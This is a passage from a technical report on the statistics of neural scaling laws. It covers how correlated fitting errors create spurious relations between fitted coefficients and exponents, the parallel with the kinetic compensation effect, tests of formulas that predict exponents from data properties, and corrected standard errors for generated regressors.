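[Cov(X, Y) + s_XY] / [Var(X) + s_X²]

The estimated slope tends to λb + (1 − λ)c, where b is the true slope, λ is the reliability of X, and c = s_XY/s_X² is the slope that noise alone would produce. If the errors are independent, c = 0 and only ordinary attenuation remains. If they are correlated, the estimate is a weighted average of the true slope and the noise slope, so it can be too steep or have the wrong sign. The usual test of a zero slope also fails, because the estimate tends to (1 − λ)c when b is zero.

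Errors in the irreducible loss E and the data exponent β tend to rise together, which can produce a slope even when the true values are unrelated. For five runs between 3.2 and 32 billion tokens, with the refitted Chinchilla values and ordinary seed noise, β has a standard error of 0.026, and c, the slope of the error in E on the error in β, is about 1.3. If the true exponents of many datasets had a standard deviation of 0.03 and no relation to E, regressing E on β would give a slope of about 0.5. Dividing by the reliability, the standard correction for attenuation, would increase this false slope to about 0.95.

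Akritas and Bershady (1996), in *Linear Regression for Astronomical Data with Measurement Errors and Intrinsic Scatter*, correct both parts of the fraction:

b̂ = [Cov(X̂, Ŷ) − mean of s_XY] / [Var(X̂) − mean of s_X²]

In the example this tends to zero, as it should. The method allows for real scatter about the line and a different covariance matrix for each unit. But its standard errors assume a large sample, and with few datasets its denominator is as unstable as the one in the classical correction.

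### A and α in the gzip fits

In Pandey's five fits, A and α are almost perfectly related. The published entries for A are treated as logarithms in the table because the standard fitting procedure works with log A, with starting values from 0 to 25 according to Mlodozeniec and Frei. The last column gives the model-size penalty A/N^α at 51 million parameters (ln N ≈ 17.7).

| Compression ratio | α | log A | Penalty at 51 million parameters |
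|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.053 | 18.2 | 0.62 |
| 0.23 | 0.881 | 15.6 | 0.93 |
| 0.32 | 0.930 | 16.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.45 | 0.882 | 15.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.559 | 9.1 | 0.42 |

Regressing log A on α gives a slope of 18.8 and a correlation of 0.997. Noise alone would give almost the same numbers, 17.7 and 0.994, but so would real differences in α. The value of log A is the height of the line at x = 0, which corresponds to a model with one parameter, whereas Pandey's smallest model has 4.2 million. If several lines have similar heights at 51 million parameters but different slopes, extending them back to one parameter spreads them out in proportion to their slopes. A therefore varies by a factor of more than 9,000 across the datasets, while the penalty at 51 million parameters varies by a factor of about two.

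Pandey reports separate p-values for the trends of A and α with compressibility, 0.048 and 0.043, but the two trends are nearly the same result. The slope for log A is −16.2, and 17.7 times the slope for α accounts for −15.4 of it. The remaining −0.8 is the trend in the logarithm of the penalty at 51 million parameters, which has a p-value of 0.42.

### Restating the coefficient at a typical size

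The cure is to rewrite the penalty as

A/N^α = H·(N/N₀)^−α

where N₀ is a typical model size and H = A/N₀^α is the penalty there. The curve is unchanged, and anyone can calculate H from published values, although α needs at least three decimals. At N₀ = 51 million, an error of 0.005 in α changes H by 9 percent. With N₀ at the mean log size, the errors of log H and α are independent, so a relation between them across datasets would be informative. In Pandey's fits their correlation is 0.63, which with five points has a p-value of 0.26.

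That correlation depends heavily on the choice of N₀.

| Reference size N₀ | Correlation between log H and α |
|---|---|
| 1 parameter (log A itself) | 0.997 |
| 9 million | 0.90 |
| 51 million | 0.63 |
| 149 million | 0.00 |
| 1 billion | −0.82 |

Counting model parameters in billions instead of ones changes the correlation between the two fitted parameters from 0.997 to −0.82. There is always a reference size N₀ that makes the correlation zero, so analysts should choose N₀ based on the design of the runs, before they compare datasets.

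The mean log size is the right reference size only for a straight-line fit with equal noise in the logarithms. The standard Chinchilla procedure compares logarithms of the total loss, which gives small models more influence on A and α because the model-size penalty makes up more of their loss. A rough calculation from Pandey's second fitted law puts the reference size nearer 9 million parameters, where the correlation is still 0.90. A covariance matrix for each fit would give log N₀ directly, as the covariance of log A and α divided by the variance of α.

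### The kinetic compensation effect

Chemists have argued about the same pattern for decades. The rate k of most reactions rises with temperature T according to the Arrhenius equation,

ln k = ln Z − Q/(RT)

where Q is the activation energy, Z is the pre-exponential factor and R is the gas constant. (Chemists usually write E and A for Q and Z.) They measure k at several temperatures and fit a straight line against 1/T. For families of related reactions, plots of ln Z against Q often form a nearly straight line, as if a higher energy barrier brought a compensating increase in Z. This is the kinetic compensation effect. The same thing happens with the enthalpies and entropies that chemists derive from such fits.

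Here 1/(RT) corresponds to log model size, and ln Z is the fitted line's height at infinite temperature. Barrie (2011), in *The mathematical origins of the kinetic compensation effect*, shows that when samples have identical true values of Q and Z, their estimates of ln Z plotted against Q will still produce a line, with slope 1/(R·T_hm), where T_hm is the harmonic mean of the experimental temperatures. The joint confidence region for the two estimates is an ellipse, usually over a thousand times as long as it is wide. For fits to the rates instead of their logarithms, Barrie derives a weighted mean temperature to replace T_hm, a change that corresponds to the shift from 51 million to 9 million parameters above.

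High correlations are easy to get from random numbers. Ruoff (2026), in *What Rate Theories Compute*, recounts an example by the chemist Otto Exner in which the logarithms of the rates at two temperatures are independent and the temperatures differ by a tenth. The derived constants then have a correlation of 0.998. Griessen and Dam (2021), in *Simple Accurate Verification of Enthalpy‐Entropy Compensation and Isoequilibrium Relationship*, simulated 500,000 sets of eight samples, with random values at four temperatures between 300 and 400 kelvin. In 92 percent of the sets, regressing enthalpy on entropy gave an R² above 0.97.

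Chemists have developed several tests for a real effect. Krug, Hunter and Grieger proposed checking whether T_hm lies outside the confidence interval for the compensation temperature, which is the slope of enthalpy against entropy. As Ruoff describes, they also recentred the data by regressing enthalpy on the free energy at T_hm, where the errors in the two quantities are uncorrelated.

Griessen and Dam's test measures where the fitted lines come closest together and how tightly they converge there, then compares both numbers with simulations of random data. For hydrogen absorption in twelve palladium nanocubes, R² was 0.979 and the lines converged well below the measured temperatures, a pattern that random data produce less than 1 percent of the time. For four polymer films measured at high temperatures, R² was 0.99999, yet the test gave only 87 percent confidence that the effect was real.

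Many compensation effects survive testing. Ruoff reports that Exner later compared the rates directly in 100 series of reactions and equilibria, finding that the relation held approximately in 78 and reaching no verdict on another 14. *Enthalpy-entropy compensation effect in chemical kinetics and experimental errors* (2016) simulated the effect of errors on 100 series and concluded that errors could hardly explain most of the reported plots. Barrie accepts in *Reply to ‘Comment on “The mathematical origins of the kinetic compensation effect”’* (2012) that some effects are genuine, but counts systematic errors as another possible source of false ones.

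Recentring does not remove systematic errors. Suppose the smallest model in some of Pandey's datasets had hardly learned anything and its penalty was too high. In a straight-line fit, this would raise both α and log H at 51 million parameters, and log H would rise 1.6 times as much as α. The slope of log H on α in Pandey's fits is 1.1, so undertrained small models could account for much of the remaining correlation.

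### Testing the gzip coefficients

The interval test by Krug and colleagues also works for scaling laws. For log A against α, the slope of 18.8 has a 95 percent interval of 16.4 to 21.3. This includes the noise slope of 17.7, so the relation could be pure noise. The test is algebraically the same as testing the recentred correlation, so the p-value is again 0.26. The rougher estimate of 16 for the noise slope lies just outside the interval, and five fits are too few to settle whether the relation is more than noise.

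The data coefficient B and its exponent β also have a correlation of 0.997, but the slope is 10.6, with an interval of 9.2 to 12.0. The mean log token count, 15.6, is far outside this interval, but that does not rule out noise as the whole explanation. The data penalty B/D^β is largest in the runs with the fewest tokens, and these runs again have the most influence on the fit. They pull the slope that noise alone would produce down towards 11.5, the logarithm of the smallest token count, which is inside the interval.

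Ruoff advises chemists to go back to the measured rates, and the equivalent here is to compare the loss curves. In the fitted laws, going from 5 million to 100 million tokens lowers the loss by 1.3 on the hardest dataset and by 0.01 on the easiest, whatever the value of E. Seed noise is far too small to produce that difference, so the datasets do differ in how the loss falls with more data, even though the correlation between B and β is not evidence of it.

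Recentring also changes how B should be read. Pandey's slope for log B against the compression ratio is −24.8, which means that harder text has a smaller data penalty after training on a single token. At 6 million tokens, the typical amount in the study, the slope for the logarithm of the penalty is +11.8 (p = 0.01), so harder text has the larger penalty, as one would expect.

### Other pairs of parameters

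The errors in the exponents α and β can also be correlated. In Pandey's fits, the fitted exponents have a correlation of 0.85 (p = 0.07). Every model size was paired with every token count, so the errors are linked mainly through E. If noise raises the fitted E, both exponents tend to rise with it, which could explain some of the correlation.

The link is much stronger if every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter. With D = kN, the two penalties become

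A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

If α and β are equal, the runs determine only the sum A + B/k^β, and any split between the two terms fits equally well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) calculates that when the exponents are close but not equal, the ratio between the best- and worst-determined directions of the fit grows as 1/(α − β)⁶, so halving the gap between the exponents makes the ratio 64 times larger. A plot of α against β from such runs would be nearly worthless without the covariance matrices.

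*Predictable Scale* (2025) fits a power law in the amount of data at each model size, which gives two parameters per size, A_N and B_N. It then chooses the pair of formulas that describes how these parameters change with model size with the lowest combined error. Using stretched exponentials for both gave a combined error of 0.1125. Using a plain power law for B_N instead gave 0.1148, which is 2 percent higher. Because both parameters come from the same fits, adding their errors partly counts the same noise twice, and a 2 percent difference is weak support for one formula over another. Replacing the coefficient with the penalty at a typical token count would separate the two trends better.

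*Neural Scaling Universality* avoids the problem by fixing the exponents at theoretical values, such as 1/3 for data, and comparing only the coefficients. Error in α̂ then no longer affects the intercept, and log B is the line's height at the mean plus a shift that is the same for every dataset with the same token counts. If the token counts differ, a wrong exponent creates false differences between the coefficients. For example, if the exponent is fixed at 1/3 but is really 0.37, two identical datasets would get coefficients about 8 percent apart if every run on one used ten times as many tokens.

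## Testing a formula that predicts the exponent from measured data properties

Some theories predict each exponent from measurable properties of the data, with no free parameters. Confirming such a theory requires the predicted and measured exponents to be equal within their errors, so a regression slope that differs from zero is not enough.

### Comparing a prediction with a measurement

Let p be the predicted exponent, with standard error s_p, and m the measured one, with standard error s_m. If the two errors are independent, the test statistic is

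z = (m − p)/√(s_p² + s_m²)

The test statistic z is the difference between the predicted and measured exponents divided by the standard error of that difference. A z beyond ±1.96 rejects the formula at the 5 percent level. If the two exponents have independent errors, with standard errors s_p and s_m, the standard error of the difference is √(s_p² + s_m²). If the same runs contributed to both exponents, their errors have a covariance c, and the standard error becomes √(s_p² + s_m² − 2c). Ignoring a positive covariance makes z too close to zero, so the test can miss a real disagreement.

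The common shortcut of checking whether the two error bars overlap has no fixed error rate. If both estimates have standard error s, their 95 percent intervals still overlap when the estimates are 3.9s apart, even though z is nearly 2.8 and the p-value is 0.006. Bars of one standard error err in the other direction, since they separate at a gap of 2s, where the p-value is still 0.16.

A small z is also weak evidence for the formula when the errors are large. A prediction of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.05 would be consistent with any precise measurement from about 0.05 to 0.25. It is more informative to report a confidence interval for m − p and compare its width with the differences in exponent between datasets.

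The formula should also outperform the simpler hypothesis that exponents are the same everywhere. If the measured exponents all lie between 0.12 and 0.16, guessing 0.14 every time is never wrong by more than 0.02, so a formula with errors of 0.02 does no better than a constant guess. This hypothesis is a serious one, since *Neural Scaling Universality* proposes something close to it. By contrast, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a simplified model of learning exactly and found that exponents depend on the statistical structure of the data.

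Some formulas can't be tested this way yet. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, derive an exponent from the redundancy of the data and the smoothness of the function the model has to learn. Unless somebody measures the smoothness independently, it acts as a free parameter that can be adjusted to match almost any exponent.

### An exponent from two decay rates of text

Cagnetta and colleagues measure both quantities in their formula, so it has no free parameters. Their theory applies to models large enough that only the amount of text limits the loss.

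1. The next token gets easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its final value by an amount proportional to n^−γ.
2. Tokens that are further apart are less strongly correlated. At a distance of n tokens, the correlation is proportional to n^−θ.
3. A model that trains on D tokens can only learn correlations that stand out from sampling noise, which is proportional to D^−1/2. The longest usable distance is therefore proportional to D^(1/(2θ)).
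4. Putting this distance into the first step gives a reducible loss proportional to D^−γ/(2θ).

The predicted data exponent is therefore

β = γ/(2θ)

(Cagnetta and colleagues write α_D where this report writes β, and β where it writes θ, so their formula is α_D = γ/(2β).) The last step assumes that a model learns to use the context within its reach faster than that reach grows.

They measured both rates in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They calculated θ by counting pairs of tokens. Counting doesn't work for γ because most long contexts occur only once, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models at each context length.

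| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (standard error) | 0.325 (0.003) | 0.265 (0.016) |
| θ (standard error) | 0.88 (0.06) | 0.94 (0.16) |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2θ) | 0.185 (0.013) | 0.141 (0.025) |

The errors in the last row follow from the rule for a ratio of two independent estimates:

(s_p/p)² = (s_γ/γ)² + (s_θ/θ)²

For TinyStories, the relative errors are 0.9 percent for γ and 6.8 percent for θ, which combine to 6.9 percent. For WikiText, they are 6 and 17 percent, which combine to 18 percent. Uncertainty in θ accounts for 98 percent of the variance of the TinyStories prediction and 89 percent for WikiText, so a better estimate of γ would hardly help.

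More text might not help much either. Cagnetta and colleagues counted pairs in the full training sets, then fitted a line to the correlations at 15 distances for TinyStories and 6 for WikiText. Some of the scatter about these lines is real structure, such as a bump at a distance of about 10 tokens. In WikiText the decay also changes at about 32 tokens. They fitted only the part before this change, because the usable distance in their experiments lies within it.

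The two predictions differ by 0.044, with a standard error of 0.028. The difference is 1.6 standard errors from zero (p = 0.12), so the formula does not firmly predict different exponents for the two texts.

### How well the exponents agree

To measure the exponents, Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of each text, with several maximum context lengths, and kept the lowest loss at each amount. They fitted a line to the logarithms of the first five points, then of the first six, and so on. The table takes the midpoints of their 95 percent intervals as the measured exponents. The "shared exponent" is the mean of the two measured values, so it has an advantage over the formula, which was not fitted to them.

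| Points fitted (TinyStories, WikiText) | Measured exponents | Errors of the formula | Error of a shared exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.186, 0.144 | 0.001, 0.003 | 0.021 |
| 8, 8 | 0.179, 0.154 | 0.006, 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 12, 8 | 0.162, 0.154 | 0.023, 0.013 | 0.004 |

The formula passes the z test in every row, with z values no larger than 1.6. It predicts much better than a shared exponent when the fits use five points, slightly better with eight, and worse with all the points. The measured exponents differ by more than five standard errors in the first two rows but by 1.2 in the last.

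The paper compares intervals instead of calculating z, but its prediction ranges, such as 0.172 to 0.198 for TinyStories, extend one standard error either side, while its measured ranges are 95 percent intervals. This mixture happens to be stricter than a proper test. For WikiText with eight points, the ranges would separate at a z of only 1.3. But it also makes the predictions look more precise than they are. The 95 percent prediction intervals are 0.160 to 0.210 for TinyStories and 0.09 to 0.19 for WikiText, and the WikiText interval contains every exponent measured on either text. Cagnetta and colleagues report an overlap for up to 10 of the 12 TinyStories points, but the intervals they print overlap for all 12.

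The drift in the TinyStories exponent is a bigger concern. Adding the last four points lowers it from 0.179 to 0.162, a drop of more than five times the standard error of the eight-point fit, so the published intervals don't include the uncertainty from choosing the fitting range. Cagnetta and colleagues expected the theory to fail for large amounts of data, once the usable distance approaches the longest context a model can read. That is a reasonable defence, but calculating the cut-off from θ in advance would make the test stricter.

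The irreducible loss may also contribute to the drift. Both γ and the measured exponents are slopes of the total loss on logarithmic axes, with no floor subtracted, so both are too small. These errors can cancel, because in this theory the loss after D tokens is the uncertainty at the usable distance. The slope against log D therefore equals the slope against log n, divided by 2θ, with or without the floor, as long as both fits cover the same context lengths. For TinyStories, γ comes from contexts of 1 to 16 tokens, but the usable distance reached a few tens of tokens. The uncertainty probably falls more slowly beyond 16 tokens, which should lower the measured exponent below the prediction, as happened here. Because no floor was subtracted, neither γ nor the measured exponent is directly comparable with the β of a Chinchilla fit, which subtracts the irreducible loss E.

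The prediction and the measurement are not fully independent, because γ comes from models trained on the same text. If the model with the most data was undertrained, its loss would be too high, especially for long contexts. This would lower both γ, and therefore the prediction, and the measured exponent, so the two would still agree. The effect is probably small. Across the architectures that Cagnetta and colleagues tried, plausible values of γ for TinyStories range from 0.31 to 0.34, so the prediction changes only from 0.176 to 0.193.

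### Collapsing curves and other architectures

Cagnetta and colleagues also test the mechanism in a way that uses more than two exponents. For each context length n, they plot the loss against the amount of training data. According to the theory, the curves should coincide after multiplying each loss by n^γ and dividing each amount of data by n^(2θ). They do so on both datasets, and the match visibly worsens when θ is more than one standard error from its estimate.

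The curves collapse partly because γ was fitted to the same losses at the largest amount of data, which forces them to line up vertically there. The horizontal alignment is better evidence, because θ comes from counting tokens and not from any model. However, Cagnetta and colleagues judged the collapse by eye. One could also estimate θ by minimising the spread between the curves, bootstrap the error, and compare the estimate with the counted value in a z test.

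LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories would probably fail that test. Their curves line up best with θ between 0.6 and 0.7, about four standard errors below the counted value of 0.88. A θ of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25, but the measured exponent is compatible with 0.185, so no single θ explains both results. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the limited range or the architecture is responsible, but leave the question open.

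Their other main reply is that two versions of GPT-2, LLaMA, the non-transformer model Mamba and a model based on counting word sequences all gave similar curves of uncertainty against context length. This is good evidence that γ describes the text and not one kind of model, but a claim about what makes texts differ still rests on only two texts. They also checked the assumption about fast learning within the usable distance. For GPT-2 on TinyStories, the losses at contexts of up to 12 tokens approached their floors faster than the predicted exponent requires.

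### Laws based on intrinsic dimension

An older group of formulas uses the intrinsic dimension d of the data. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) predicted the model-size exponent from d. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) derived a different formula for language models.

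Sharma and Kaplan picture a network as dividing the data into small cells and fitting a flat surface in each. Covering a d-dimensional space with cells of side s takes about s^(−d) cells, and the number of cells is proportional to the number of parameters N. Within a cell, a flat surface differs from a smooth function by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d), which gives α ≈ 4/d.

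| Study | Formula | Real datasets | How d was estimated | Agreement on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | α ≈ 4/d | 4 image, 1 text | Mainly two nearest neighbours | Good for one image dataset, poor for text |
| Bahri and colleagues | β ≈ 4/d | 5 image | Average over 2, 3 and 4 neighbours | "Less clear" |
| Havrilla and Liao | β = 2/(2 + d) | 3 text | Maximum likelihood, 20 neighbours | Within 0.02, mostly too high |

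All three studies estimate d from distances between data points. For text, and for the images in Sharma and Kaplan, the points are the activations in the last layer of a trained network. The two-neighbour method divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. If the density of points is locally even, the share of ratios above μ is μ^−d, so the slope of a line fitted on logarithmic axes gives d. Large dimensions are hard to measure because the two distances are nearly equal. The typical second neighbour is 7 percent further away than the first when d is 10, but only 0.8 percent further when d is 90.

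Sharma and Kaplan tested the methods on artificial data with known dimensions from 2 to 128. The two-neighbour estimates were reliable up to about 20 and usually too low above that, though for some shapes they were too high. Using more neighbours tends to lower the estimate. The statistical errors were often small, but Sharma and Kaplan warn that systematic errors may be larger. If the estimate of d is 20 percent too low, the predicted exponent 4/d is 25 percent too high, and a standard error based on resampling the points would not include this bias.

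The formula is most accurate on artificial data, where researchers control the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks that used 2 to 19 input features. The estimated d closely matched 4/α. The number of features, which is known exactly, fitted less well, rising by 5.5 instead of 4 for each unit of 1/α. Sharma and Kaplan attribute this partly to random teachers that do not make full use of their inputs. Selecting the most nonlinear teachers, with up to 9 features, lowered the slope to 4.6. They also concede that errors in measuring d could make the theory appear more accurate than it is. Bahri and colleagues used the number of inputs, from 2 to 9, as d and found that the exponent for the amount of data closely matched 4/d.

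Sharma and Kaplan found that 4/α matched d well for the CIFAR-10 image dataset. But even their smallest networks overfitted the data, so they could not estimate the error in α, which is needed to calculate z. The power laws were less clear on the other three datasets. Bahri and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with five image datasets for one of the architectures, and did not find the clear relation seen in the artificial data. They also found that widening a network raised its exponent until the width reached a critical value, so exponents from narrow networks depend partly on the network's width.

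GPT-2's measured exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan estimated d at 90 or more, which predicts an exponent of at most 0.044. They consider this consistent with the law because they treat 4/d as a lower limit on α. If a task splits into independent parts, a network can learn each part separately, and the part with the largest dimension determines the exponent. They confirmed this with combined teachers, where the total dimension was the sum of the parts' dimensions but 4/α matched only the largest one. The argument is sound, but it makes the law much harder to refute, because only an exponent significantly below 4/d would count against it.

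The estimate of d for GPT-2 also depends on where one measures it. Tokens from a single passage gave about 7, the first attention layer gave 50 to 80, and the later layers gave over 90. The first-layer value would have matched the theory, but Sharma and Kaplan did not use it because that layer does not hold everything the model uses to predict the next token.

Havrilla and Liao trained 125-million-parameter models on OpenWebText, database code and TinyStories. Their predictions came within 0.02 of the measured exponents. But all three measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, so guessing 0.125 for every dataset would have come within 0.025. The formula did correctly give TinyStories the largest exponent, which a random ranking would do one time in three.

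Estimating d with a different network can change the predictions by as much as the claimed accuracy. On The Pile, a large mixed text dataset, d rose from 15.6 with a 410-million-parameter model to 20.0 with a 12.8-billion-parameter one, which lowers the predicted exponent from 0.114 to 0.091. On OpenWebText, which Havrilla and Liao use as a stand-in for GPT-2's training text, d was between about 16 and 19, much lower than the value Sharma and Kaplan found for GPT-2. The two studies selected tokens differently and used different numbers of neighbours.

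The measured exponents are not reliable to within 0.02 either. For TinyStories, Havrilla and Liao obtained less than 0.15, while Cagnetta and colleagues obtained 0.16 to 0.19, possibly because Cagnetta and colleagues tuned the training settings for every amount of data, whereas Havrilla and Liao list one default set for all runs. Each group's formula roughly matches the exponents that group measured.

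**A test without d.** Havrilla and Liao also predict α = 2/d for model size. Combining this with their formula for data eliminates the dimension:

β = α/(1 + α)

This relation holds for any smoothness of the target function, so a wrong assumption about smoothness cannot explain a failed prediction. From the measured α, it predicts β = 0.070 for GPT-2, against a measured 0.095, and 0.25 for Chinchilla, against 0.28. For the reverse calculation, from Chinchilla's β to α, the paper reports a predicted α of 0.33, close to the published 0.34, but its formula gives 0.28/0.72, or 0.39.

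Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla law allows a proper test because it includes standard errors. Its α of 0.348 implies a β of 0.258, with a standard error of 0.011, but the fitted β is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. The gap is 4.7 standard errors if the two errors are independent, and 3.5 in the worst case, where they are perfectly negatively correlated. This result contradicts the claim that the rate of learning is exactly the minimum guaranteed by the theorems, but it is consistent with the theorems themselves, which allow faster learning.

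### Testing for a slope of one

With more datasets, an analyst can plot measured exponents (m) against predicted ones (p) and check whether the points follow the line m = p. Ordinary regression is unsuitable for this check because errors in the predictions shrink the slope (attenuation). Suppose a formula is exactly right, the true exponents have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the standard errors are 0.02 for predictions and 0.01 for measurements. The slope of m on p then tends to 0.69, and with enough datasets an ordinary test would reject the correct formula.

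One way round this is to regress the difference m − p on a weighted mean of the two,

w = (m/s_m² + p/s_p²)/(1/s_m² + 1/s_p²)

which in the example is 0.8m + 0.2p. With these weights, the error in w is uncorrelated with the error in m − p. If the true slope is one, the new regression therefore has a true slope of zero, and the usual test works. An intercept different from zero means that the predictions are all too high or too low by the same amount. If real exponents scatter around the formula, the variance of that scatter should be added to s_m².

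If the formula has no free parameters, the analyst can also test it on all the datasets at once without a regression. The test sums z² over the datasets and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dataset. For the two texts of Cagnetta and colleagues, using all the fitted points, the sum is 2.7 and the p-value is 0.26. The line through the two texts has a slope of only about 0.2, but the errors are so large that this is just 1.2 standard errors from one.

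Taking logarithms of a formula such as α = 4/d gives log α = log 4 − log d. A regression can then test whether α is inversely proportional to d by checking for a slope of −1, and test the factor of 4 by checking the intercept. If the estimates of d are all too low by the same percentage, only the intercept changes. But the known underestimation mainly affects dimensions above 20, so it compresses the large values of log d and makes the slope steeper than −1 even if the law is true. An analyst can reduce this problem by running the estimator on artificial data with known dimension and the same number of points, then using the results to correct the estimates before the regression.

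The number of datasets also limits how well the formula can be tested against the simpler hypothesis that all datasets share one exponent. If the formula in the example is right, predicted and measured exponents have a correlation of 0.79, and a test on eight datasets would reject a shared exponent about two-thirds of the time. With three datasets, the correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

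## When one calibration supplies every data point

Adding datasets makes a second-stage regression more accurate only if each dataset has its own error. In many studies, a single reference curve or scoring scale converts raw results into the regression's data points, so an error in that curve or scale affects every point. Economists worked out most of the consequences in the 1980s for regressions that use an earlier regression's output as a predictor.

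### Generated regressors

A typical question was whether expected growth in the money supply affects output. Nobody can observe expectations, so economists regressed money growth z on information W that people had beforehand,

z = πW + η

and used the fitted value ẑ = π̂W in place of the expected part, πW. This fitted value is the generated regressor. If output follows y = γπW + e, then in terms of the fitted value

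y = γẑ + e − γ(π̂ − π)W

*Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors* (Pagan, 1984) gives the main results for such regressions. In large samples, the estimate of γ approaches the true value because the last term contains only one error, π̂ − π, which shrinks as the first regression gets more data. Separately fitted exponents behave differently because each new dataset adds a new error.

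The printed standard error of γ is too small, because the software treats ẑ as exact. If both regressions use the same observations, and e and η are independent, the true variance is

1 + γ²σ_η²/σ_e²

times the printed one, where σ_η and σ_e are the standard deviations of the two noise terms. With γ = 1 and equal noise, the true standard error is 41 percent larger than the printed one. When γ is zero the ratio is 1, so the ordinary test of a zero slope remains valid in large samples.

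Pagan also considered regressions on the residual z − ẑ, the unexpected part of money growth. The printed standard error is correct in that case, because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with W and the extra term drops out. For the expected part, using z itself as the predictor and W as an instrument gives the same slope as the naive regression, with a correct standard error.

For large-sample results to hold, the first stage, where the curve is fitted, must also have a large sample. If a researcher rates a thousand models with a curve fitted to twenty training runs, the slope converges to the value implied by that curve, even if the curve is wrong.

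Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2023), in *Standard Error Biases When Using Generated Regressors in Accounting Research*, list predicted values and fitted coefficients among the regressors that cause understated standard errors, and find that the bias grows as the regressor gets less precise. In simulations for *Finite-Sample Properties of Model Specification Tests for Multivariate Dynamic Regression Models* (Moriya and Noda, 2026), tests whose variance formulas ignored the first estimation step rejected true hypotheses too often. When the predictors come from machine-learning models, the first step can also leave a large bias in the final estimate. Escanciano and Pérez-Izquierdo (2023), in *Automatic Locally Robust GMM with Machine-Learning-Generated Regressors*, developed a correction that removed 85 to 95 percent of that bias in their simulations.

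### Correcting the standard error

Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, gave a general formula for the corrected covariance matrix of the second-stage coefficients. In the notation of Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, it is

V₂ + V₂(C V₁ Cᵀ − R V₁ Cᵀ − C V₁ Rᵀ)V₂

- V₁ is the covariance matrix of the first-stage parameters.
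- V₂ is the covariance matrix that the software prints for the second stage, treating the first-stage parameters as exact.
- C measures how strongly the second-stage fit responds to the first-stage parameters. For each observation, the analyst takes the derivatives of the second-stage log-likelihood with respect to both sets of parameters, multiplies them, and adds up the products.
- R measures how far the same noise affects both stages. It is the sum of products of the second-stage derivatives and the first-stage ones.

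The product V₂C gives the change in the second-stage coefficients per unit change in each first-stage parameter. If the two stages use separate data, R is zero. For one slope and one first-stage parameter, the formula then becomes

true variance = printed variance + (change in slope per unit of the parameter)² × variance of the parameter

An analyst can find that change numerically by altering the parameter slightly and rerunning the second stage. With several parameters, the calculation also includes their covariances.

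The correction can be large. Hardin's example uses data on 100 credit card applicants. The first stage predicts each applicant's chance of acceptance, and the second uses that prediction to help explain how many derogatory credit reports the applicant has. The correction raises the standard error of the prediction's coefficient from 3.7 to 10.8. It also leaves the coefficient on monthly spending, an ordinary predictor in the same regression, 1.6 standard errors below zero instead of 3.4. By contrast, Terza (2016), in *Simpler standard errors for two-stage optimization estimators*, found that ignoring the first stage distorted the test statistics by only about 9 percent on average in a study of smoking and birthweight. Terza also shows that the terms with R are zero for the most common two-stage estimators, so the correction can only increase the variance.

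A more general method is to stack the equations from both stages. Each stage's estimates solve a set of equations. In a least-squares trend, for example, the residuals must sum to zero and be uncorrelated with the predictor. Newey and McFadden (1994), in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, treat both sets as one system, so the usual variance formula for a single estimator covers all the parameters at once. In Hardin's simulations, stacking and the Murphy-Topel formula both gave intervals with roughly the right coverage when the model was correct, but stacking did better when the noise varied with a predictor.

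Newey and McFadden also explain that no correction is necessary when a wrong first-stage value would still leave the second-stage estimate consistent, because first-stage error then does not affect that estimate's large-sample variance. The estimated weights in a meta-regression meet this condition, since wrong weights make the slope less precise but do not bias it, whereas an error in a reference curve carries over to the slope.

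A bootstrap that repeats both stages needs no derivatives:

1. Draw a new sample of the calibration runs, with replacement, and refit the curve.
2. Use the new curve to recalculate the value for every unit.
3. Draw a new sample of units and run the second regression.
4. Repeat a thousand times or more, and take the spread of the slopes as the standard error.

Skipping the first two steps gives an error as misleadingly small as the printed one. If some observations belong to both stages, the analyst should draw them once and use the same draw in both.

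### Errors in the intercept and errors in the slope

If the calibration error changes the outcome of unit i by d_i, the slope on a predictor x changes by

Σ(x_i − x̄)d_i / Σ(x_i − x̄)²

which is the slope from regressing the errors on the predictor. An error shared equally by all units therefore moves only the intercept, and an error that changes along the predictor moves the slope.

If a calibration error makes every outcome 10 percent too large, the slope and its reported standard error are also 10 percent too large. The p-value doesn't change, so the trend is real but its size is wrong. This uniform stretching is a special case, and other calibration errors can create a trend where none exists, for instance if the scale is accurate for old models but reads too high for new ones.

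### Parabolas at each compute budget

The Chinchilla team's second method fits a parabola at each compute budget. The design of the experiment is the shared source of error in these fits, because the researcher uses the same kind of grid of model sizes and the same approximation at every budget. According to Czech and colleagues, DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all used this method.

A parabola is symmetric about its minimum, but the true loss curve rises faster on one side unless α equals β, so the fitted minimum lies slightly to one side of the true one. If every grid is centred on the true optimum, the size of this shift depends on α, β, the width of the grid and the number of points, but not on the budget. The shift therefore doesn't change the fitted exponent relating the optimum to the budget.

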